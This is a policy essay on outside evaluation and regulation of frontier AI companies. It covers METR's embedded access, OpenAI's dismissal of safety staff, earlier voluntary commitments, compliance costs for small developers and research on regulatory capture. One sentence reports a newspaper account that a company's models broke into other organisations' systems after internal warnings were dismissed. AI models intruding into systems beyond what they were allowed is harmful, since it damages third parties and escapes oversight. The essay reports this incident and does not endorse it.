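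The free use seems the least troubling of these, since METR used it mostly to analyse Anthropic's data. The social ties are a better reason for concern, because an industry can capture its regulators through a shared outlook. But Gyges wrote before METR published its disagreement with Anthropic, and that disagreement counts against the conclusion that METR cannot be a meaningful check at all.

The comparison also fails in METR's favour, because METR can publish its findings, while bank examiners' reports are confidential and depositors normally never learn what they contain. But METR depends far more on publication. Examiners can have a bank fined without publishing anything, whereas METR has no such power and can only inform people, so each redaction leaves it with less to tell them.

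Legal powers do not guarantee results either. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings against it when it failed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that its supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators, which would stop a company from ending their access, but someone with authority would still have to act on their findings.

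### The dismissals at OpenAI

Altman had promised evaluators the same kind of access, but in October OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment employees, apparently in part because of their dealings with outsiders. The three, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, then wrote to the company's safety committees. Their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, said that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with independent safety organisations.

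Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact while OpenAI investigated an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The letter says OpenAI was still developing its policies for such investigations and that Korbak made every effort to follow them as they stood. Mikita Balesni had been working on an agreement among companies to keep their models' reasoning readable so that people can monitor it. He says senior people at OpenAI knew about this work and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

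Jasmine Wang's case was different. She had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting, and says she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it. The department failed to remove it. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information for a news article about new model designs that would be harder to monitor.

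The letter gives one side of the dispute, and OpenAI holds the internal records that could settle it. The letter responds to what amounts to an accusation that the three mishandled confidential information. Any frontier developer has good reason to take such mishandling seriously, since a careless disclosure could help a competitor or someone trying to steal a model. An employee cannot decide alone which secrets an outside group should have. But if the three are right that their conduct was normal a month earlier, OpenAI should have made the new limits clear before dismissing people for crossing them.

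The effect on other employees matters whoever is right. Outside evaluators rely on staff to tell them where to look, as METR did in its interviews at Anthropic. An employee who isn't sure which conversations are allowed will say less, and the evaluator may never learn what it missed. On the day OpenAI signed the accord, The New York Times reported that the company's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models started breaking into other organisations' systems, according to Basu. An embedded evaluator would need to hear warnings like these.

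The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to stop working with METR or to restrict evaluators much more tightly. OpenAI kept working with METR, and in mid-November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay. An agreed scope sounds narrower than the "ongoing, employee-like access" that, according to the letter, Altman had promised, though how much narrower depends on what each organisation may examine. A delay could matter a great deal if the findings concerned a model that OpenAI was about to release.

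### How well companies kept earlier promises

The companies had made promises at the White House before the accord. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made commitments to the Biden administration. They promised internal and external security testing, and public reports on their systems' capabilities, limits and risks, according to Tech Policy Press' *Three reasons the White House AI commitments are a game changer*. Nine more companies joined later, the last of them Apple in 2024.

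Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, but the average was only a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where the average was 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero. A zero means that outsiders could not tell whether the company had kept its word, since it may have good security that it doesn't describe in public.

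At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made a more specific promise. Each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, setting limits above which it considered risks intolerable. It would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those limits. Four more companies joined later. Twelve of the twenty had published frameworks by late 2025, though not all on time. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit, missed its own deadline for the final version, and published it in August 2025.

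The frameworks also varied in quality. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Lily Stelling and colleagues, 2025) compared the twelve with risk management in other dangerous industries and gave them scores between 8 and 35 percent. That is a demanding standard for a new field, and the scores measure how good the frameworks were, not whether companies followed them. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and not publishing details of its safety testing until weeks later. Google said it was honouring its commitments.

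The newest pledge is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. A safety group complained that the pledge lacked teeth, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

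| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7, later 16 | 16, later 20 | 6 | 10, with 6 countries |
| Outside checks | External security testing | Outside evaluations "as appropriate" | An outside auditor or evaluator | Testing "where appropriate" |
| Promise to inform the public | Reports on capabilities, limits and risks | Safety frameworks | None | Alerts shared among signatories |
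| Deadline | None | February 2025, for the frameworks | 31 December 2026, for hiring auditors | None |

The accord goes further on outside audits and the board's role than the 2023 commitments did, but it drops their promise to inform the public. Wang and colleagues could score the companies in 2025 only because the earlier promises concerned things outsiders could look up. If the new auditors report only to board committees, nobody will be able to produce a similar score for the accord.

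### Whether promises lead to laws

The case for voluntary commitments is that companies can try out a practice before a legislature makes it compulsory. This happened with safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote theirs by the end of 2023, the Seoul commitments spread the idea to other companies, and California made them compulsory for large developers in 2025. The trial period was useful because Anthropic had trouble applying its first policy.

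A public promise can also have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and Tech Policy Press argued in 2023 that the records companies kept to meet their commitments could become evidence in such cases. This works better for a specific promise, such as publishing a report, than for a vague promise to behave responsibly.

Critics reply that voluntary promises can let companies write the standard and give legislators an excuse to wait. Tech Policy Press' *How tech companies can make recent AI commitments count* found the 2023 commitments vague on accountability, enforcement and timelines. It reported that they were to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", but more than three years after they were made, Congress had passed no such rules. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist quoted by TechTarget,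 doubted that good intentions would restrain a profit-driven industry.

Furchtgott-Roth and Arner also objected from the right. *Artificial Intelligence Meets Artificial Regulation* argued that the 2023 agreement was "anything but voluntary", because the White House planned it and may have offered favours or made threats to get signatures. They had no direct evidence of either, but the worry is more plausible in 2026, after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to shut off two models with a single letter in June. A company in that position would find it hard to refuse an invitation from the president. Whether such a deal is too strict or too lenient, it can avoid the public hearings and votes that a law requires.

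It is hard to show that the voluntary commitments delayed any law, since Congress has been slow to regulate technology with or without them. States passed laws while the commitments were in force, and California built directly on them. Such commitments seem to help pass laws where legislators already want to act. The critics' fear of delay is better founded in Washington, where the president who signed the accord also said that AI companies should police themselves.

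The accord weakens one argument against legislation, that outside audits are unworkable. Bills pending in Congress would require the largest developers to pay for such audits, and six companies have now promised to have auditors in place by the end of December. The six will find it hard to make that argument, but they can still object to who chooses the auditors, what standard the auditors apply and how much they publish.

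## Whether safety rules favour the largest developers

When Dario Amodei asked Congress on 30 November 2026 to require outside auditors and embedded evaluators, David Sacks objected that these were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but smaller developers could not, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *AI leaders beg*. Sacks also said the plan would not work at all for "the long tail of small custom models" now spreading through businesses, whereas a large laboratory sells a single family of models and so needs few assessments.

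He had been making this case for months. In August he accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026) answered in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of trying to create a DMV* that licensing does not necessarily lead to regulatory capture and that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. Both points are true, but an industry can thrive while its small companies disappear. The effect on competition depends on how much compliance costs and who pays for it.

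### A fixed cost and an exemption

Suppose audits and evaluators cost every developer $10 million a year, whatever its size. The table shows the burden on four hypothetical companies, first with no exemption and then with one for companies that spend less than $500 million a year.

| Yearly budget | Share of budget, no exemption | Share of budget, with exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 0.5% | 0.5% |
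| $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $100 million | 10% | 0 |
| $50 million | 20% | 0 |

Without an exemption, Sacks is right. The smallest company pays forty times as large a share of its budget as the largest. The exemption frees the two small companies, but the one with $600 million still pays more than three times as large a share as the largest does. Of the three smaller companies, it is also the most likely to become a serious competitor at the frontier. The exemption also means that a company that grows from $499 million to $501 million owes the full $10 million. A levy proportional to spending would avoid both problems. At 0.5 percent, the largest company would still pay $10 million, while the company with $600 million would pay $3 million.

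Start-ups that build on a large laboratory's models would also pay slightly higher prices. Kahn reports that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue. If it passed on a $10 million cost in full, its customers would pay about 15 cents more for every $1,000 they spend.

A requirement to assess every model could cost firms that customise models more than large laboratories. If each assessment cost $1 million, a laboratory that releases four models a year would pay $4 million, while a firm that adapts an open model for each of 200 business customers would owe $200 million, probably more than it earns. An exemption based on company size would protect that firm while it was small, but not a large software company doing the same harmless work. A sensible rule therefore has to depend on the model as well as the company.

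### Which developers the rules cover

Most of the laws and proposals test both. The last column below is for a developer that spends $100 million a year and earns less.

| Law or proposal | Who must accept outside checks | Would the $100 million developer? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act | Nobody | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | No |
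| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Over 10^26 operations, $1 billion in AI spending over three years and $50 million in revenue | No |
| Anthropic's June framework | Over 10^25 operations, and either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | No |
| OpenAI's June blueprint | Developers of the "most capable" models | Unclear |
| Hassabis's standards body | Developers of models above a benchmark score | Yes, if its model scores high enough |

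The EU's AI Act has no revenue test for its duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, so a small company that trained one would have to test and secure it, though the Act does not require an outside evaluator. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

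In late 2026, Sacks objected mainly to the figure of 10^25 operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that leading models use about 100 times as much. The figure is no longer the frontier, since the research group Epoch AI had counted more than thirty models above it by mid-2025. But Anthropic's published framework applies only to companies that also pass one of the two financial tests, so a start-up with a large model and little money would be exempt. The framework also adjusts the revenue test for inflation.

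Sacks may have been describing a different text. In October he wrote that an "Anthropic-written" bill was circulating in Congress and would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). If that draft left out the financial tests, he had a good point. He also said that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, so the disagreement is smaller than the phrase "regulatory capture" suggests, and part of it is about which companies the rules should cover.

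The criteria that determine which developers are covered can also change. Anthropic's framework would have an agency review them at least once a year, and a start-up's investors might reasonably worry that a later review would subject the company to the rules.

Amodei overstated his case too. In an August post, he wrote that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones, and that SB 53 "completely" exempts companies below its revenue threshold. But a smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish a transparency report. That requirement makes little practical difference, because few small companies can afford to train such a model.

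### What compliance might cost

The $10 million in the example is invented, and real estimates are scarce. *ai 2027*, a post on the blog From the New World, cites an estimate by the policy analyst Will Rinehart that complying with one American reporting rule could take a business up to 1,140 hours. The Commerce Department proposed the rule in 2024 to make developers report very large training runs, but never finalized it. At $200 an hour, 1,140 hours would cost $228,000, or about 0.2 percent of a $100 million budget. The post warns of dozens of such rules applying to tens of thousands of companies, but the department expected this one to cover no more than fifteen.

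METR's work at Anthropic gives a rough idea of what evaluators cost. Its first assessment there took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. If each costs $500,000 a year, the assessment cost about $260,000, and keeping all six METR staff at Anthropic for a year would cost about $3 million. These sums leave out the time Anthropic's own staff spent answering questions, the company's tests, and its security. Protecting a model from a foreign intelligence service could easily cost more than everything else together.

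A company that can afford a frontier training run can probably afford an evaluator. *ninety five theses on ai*, a list of short arguments posted on the forum LessWrong, holds that safety testing for training runs above $100 million is not a meaningful barrier compared with the cost of the computing. That seems right based on the figures above, at least for testing, because $3 million is 3 percent of a $100 million run and most frontier companies spend far more than $100 million.

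The fixed-cost objection is stronger against rules on uses of AI, which cover much smaller companies. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that the quality management system the AI Act requires for high-risk software would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. A start-up with an annual budget of €2 million would spend roughly 10 to 17 percent of it on set-up alone. A company that already had such a system, as many makers of medical devices do, would pay much less.

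### Privacy, tobacco and social media

The best evidence on how digital rules affect small companies comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked more than 27,000 websites and the outside suppliers whose technology they used for advertising or counting visitors. A week after the law took effect, websites were using 15 percent fewer of these suppliers for EU visitors. They tended to keep the biggest ones, especially Google and Facebook, and market concentration rose by 17 percent. Overall, these changes faded by the end of 2018, but they lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

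Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found a larger effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. Using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019, they estimated that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the arrival of new ones. Other things changed at Google in those years, so a before-and-after comparison cannot show that the law caused the whole decline. But a working paper by Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022), which compared companies by how much they sold in Europe, also found that the law did harm. It reduced the profits of exposed companies by about 8 percent on average and by nearly twice that for small technology companies. Large technology companies showed no significant loss.

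These studies are a warning, but GDPR covers almost every business that handles personal data, even a small shop with a mailing list. A law that exempts small AI developers should not drive them out in the same way. However, the study of websites suggests that exempt developers could still lose customers. Websites probably kept Google partly because they trusted it to comply. If hospitals and banks come to expect audited models, an exempt start-up may have to pay for an audit anyway or lose the contract.

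Tobacco is the example critics of Anthropic should find most useful. Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro and sold about half of all American cigarettes, joined many public health groups in supporting the 2009 law that let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco. Its main rivals opposed the law and called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because limits on advertising would make it harder for them to win customers from the leading brand. McDaniel and Malone (2005) had studied Philip Morris's internal documents and found that it wanted regulation mainly to repair its reputation and improve its position in lawsuits. Philip Morris still had about half of the cigarette market ten years after the law passed, so the law may have protected its lead but did not increase it.

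The law had a clearer effect on newer products. It required them to get the FDA's permission, and in 2016 the agency extended this rule to e-cigarettes. By the end of 2024, every e-cigarette the agency had authorised belonged to one of three large tobacco companies. Many small makers had applied and failed, and unauthorised e-cigarettes, mostly from China, had taken a large share of sales. Requiring prior approval for every AI model could likewise shut out small developers and lead users to unapproved Chinese open models, which anyone can download. However, the tobacco law had no comparable exemption for small companies, and leadership changes hands far more often in AI than in cigarettes.

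Facebook's behaviour most resembles that of the AI companies. In March 2019 Mark Zuckerberg wrote in The Washington Post that the internet needed new rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and moving data between services. Two years later he suggested to Congress that platforms should keep their protection from lawsuits over users' posts only if they had systems for removing unlawful material. Facebook already had such systems, as well as tens of thousands of people working on safety and security. A new social network would have had to build its own systems, though Zuckerberg said the requirement could vary with a platform's size.

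Congress did not adopt the idea, but in 2022 the EU passed a law on online content that put the strictest duties on the largest platforms. Meta went to court over the fee for its supervision, and in January 2025 Zuckerberg accused Europe of institutionalising censorship. Meta's general request for rules therefore predicted little about how it would react to a particular one. The economics of AI differ from those of social media, because people stay on a social network to be with their friends, while a business can change its AI supplier fairly easily.

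### Research on influence over AI policy

Researchers who study regulatory capture in AI policy worry less about barriers to competition than Sacks does. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 anonymous interviews with policy experts, most of them in the United States and none employed by a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most of the experts thought that capture had not yet happened in US policy. Most also feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Companies using regulation to affect competition came up in only three interviews.

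Asked which channels of influence mattered, experts in fifteen interviews named agenda-setting, in which companies steer what policymakers discuss and which solutions seem natural. Advocacy, such as private meetings and lobbying, came up in thirteen interviews, influence over academics in ten, control of information in nine, and the media and the status of technology executives in seven each. Donations came up in four, and procedural obstruction and overwhelming officials with information in one each. Most of the remaining channels, including jobs for former officials, came up in three to six.

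These numbers count what experts brought up, so they don't show that agenda-setting is almost four times as powerful as donations. They are also dated, because the interviews took place in January and February 2024, before the AI super PACs existed. One expert thought AI companies were not yet seeking protection from competitors because they had yet to commercialise their products successfully. That reason no longer applies to a company with Anthropic's revenue. An argument that has held up better came from another expert, who thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars.

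Wei and colleagues also collected verifiable facts. In 2023 the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 percent, and industry hired 85 percent of them. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, moved to Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. This is good evidence that industry had access to lawmakers, but it does not establish that any law came out differently.

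In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for capture in 100 news articles about the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. They found 249 cases that fitted one of 27 patterns. The most common involved claims that regulation stifles innovation or is needless red tape, and companies breaking or stretching existing laws. The study is a useful record of the arguments and tactics that journalists reported, but a weak measure of capture. A company can sincerely say that a rule will slow innovation, and sometimes it will be right, while breaking a privacy law is different from capturing the people who write one.

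Companies' comments to regulators offer a more direct test. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* examined 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal requests for views on AI policy. For comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, governments and trade associations gave 1.7 to 2.4 times as many references as businesses did, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. This is the opposite of what we would expect if companies were overwhelming officials with technical evidence. However, companies' trade associations cited laws more than three times as often as the companies themselves, so businesses may leave some of the formal argument to them.

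The study found little support for the idea that industry can capture regulators through the information in public comments alone. But references are a poor measure of what a company knows, because a laboratory can describe its own unreleased model without citing a source, and nobody else can contradict it. The study also could not account for private meetings or determine whether any comment changed a rule.

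Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies' safety work can itself weaken regulation. In their account, a company develops an evaluation or an alignment technique, presents it as the responsible way to handle a risk, and draws regulators towards a voluntary standard that industry controls. They explain how this could happen and give examples, but do not measure how often it does. California's SB 53 fits this account only partly. It drew on the laboratories' own safety policies, but the state turned a voluntary practice into a legal duty.

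Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, who had warned that an industry can exploit demands for more evidence, also proposed fifteen ways governments could gather evidence. Many of these would give outsiders more information about what developers are doing.

### Two opposite charges

People who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture often mean opposite things. Sacks and many investors say companies want strict rules to shut out rivals. Consumer groups and unions more often say companies want weak rules or none, a charge that needs different evidence. Noah (2026) calls for regulation in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

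| | Strict rules to shut out rivals | Weak rules or none |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for it | The company opposes exemptions for small rivals, or its rivals close after the rule takes effect | Legislators adopt the company's changes, and the public is left less protected |
| Evidence against it | The company asks for limits that bind itself more than its rivals | The company supports binding duties that it does not already meet |
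| Best example so far | Anthropic's support for SB 53, which requires much of what it already did | The 2025 campaign for a moratorium on state AI laws |

The evidence for the first charge is weaker. Most of the proposals exempt small companies, and no frontier safety law has been in force long enough for anyone to measure its effect on competition. The best support comes from an expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues, who said that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law so that competitors have to spend as much. That could be true of Anthropic and SB 53. It would explain much less about the waiting period Amodei proposed in November, because Anthropic would have to wait too.

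There is more evidence for the second charge. OpenAI got some of the changes it wanted in the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic got many of those it wanted in SB 1047. Four of the largest technology companies lobbied for the moratorium on state laws. But there is no proof that the public ended up worse off. A critic of SB 1047 can argue that Anthropic's amendments improved a badly drafted bill, and this can't be tested because Newsom vetoed the bill.

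Both charges could be true of a company that wanted a mild federal law to block stricter state ones. It would escape the harsher rules, while rivals with poorer safety practices would pay to catch up. OpenAI's June blueprint is detailed on pre-emption, but the Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that it left policymakers to build much of what its other proposals need in order to work. This is consistent with such a strategy, but one would also expect it from a company that knew what it disliked about state laws and did not yet know how to test a superintelligent model.

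Internal documents could settle some of this dispute, as they did for Philip Morris. Until they appear, outsiders' impressions are weak evidence for either side. Albergotti (2025) wrote that October, in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, that in his experience as a reporter Amodei and Jack Clark were not faking their concern. He may be right, but a sincere executive can still ask for a rule that helps the company. The accusers deserve the same scrutiny. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some companies and investors that complain of regulatory capture, because the complaint serves their interests.

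### Expertise and private regulators

Companies defend their influence by pointing out that regulators need their expertise. They are partly right, since only the developer knows what happened in a training run, and an official who refused to talk to it would write bad rules. Dickinson sees this dependence as a reason for concern, because the companies that officials turn to for help have an interest in the answer. He thinks AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because the technology changes fast and a few companies hold most of the resources.

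A company has to supply the facts about its model, and a law can punish it for lying. How much risk the public should accept is a judgement on which the company has no special authority. A former congressional staff member told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to have their fights "in the technical weeds", where they know more than anyone else. A government can also hire its own experts, as Britain did when it created its AI Security Institute with an initial £100 million, though many of the people it needs have worked for the laboratories or may want to later.

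Some scholars would prefer that private bodies regulate AI companies under government supervision. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, proposes that governments set the goals and license several private regulators, and that every AI company hire one. Private regulators could pay for scarce experts and change their methods faster than an agency can. The government would oversee perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. Ball's scheme is a voluntary version of this idea.

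A private regulator that sells its services to AI companies has a reason to please them. *Regulatory Markets* acknowledges that regulators and companies might collude to cheat on the government's goals. *Both eyes open* (2023) argues that a market with many private regulators is more likely to resist capture than a single public regulator, but its mathematical model does not include capture. In the model, if the government rewards private regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour, companies adjust to how hard the regulators are looking, and the regulators lose their reason to develop better tests. The paper recommends always paying them unless they miss something they should have found.

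Other plans try to limit companies' choice of who evaluates them. Americans for Responsible Innovation would let developers pick an accredited verifier but would also have the government assign audits. Anthropic suggests assigning some evaluators at random and paying them from a common industry fund. The fund would also help address Sacks's objection if larger companies paid more into it.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that these details matter a great deal. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 factories over two years in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. Auditors under the old system often reported pollution just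 below the legal limit when it was higher. Those under the new system reported far more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. An AI regulator could copy the random assignment and the central fund. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because nobody yet has an instrument that measures a model's danger as a probe in a chimney measures smoke.
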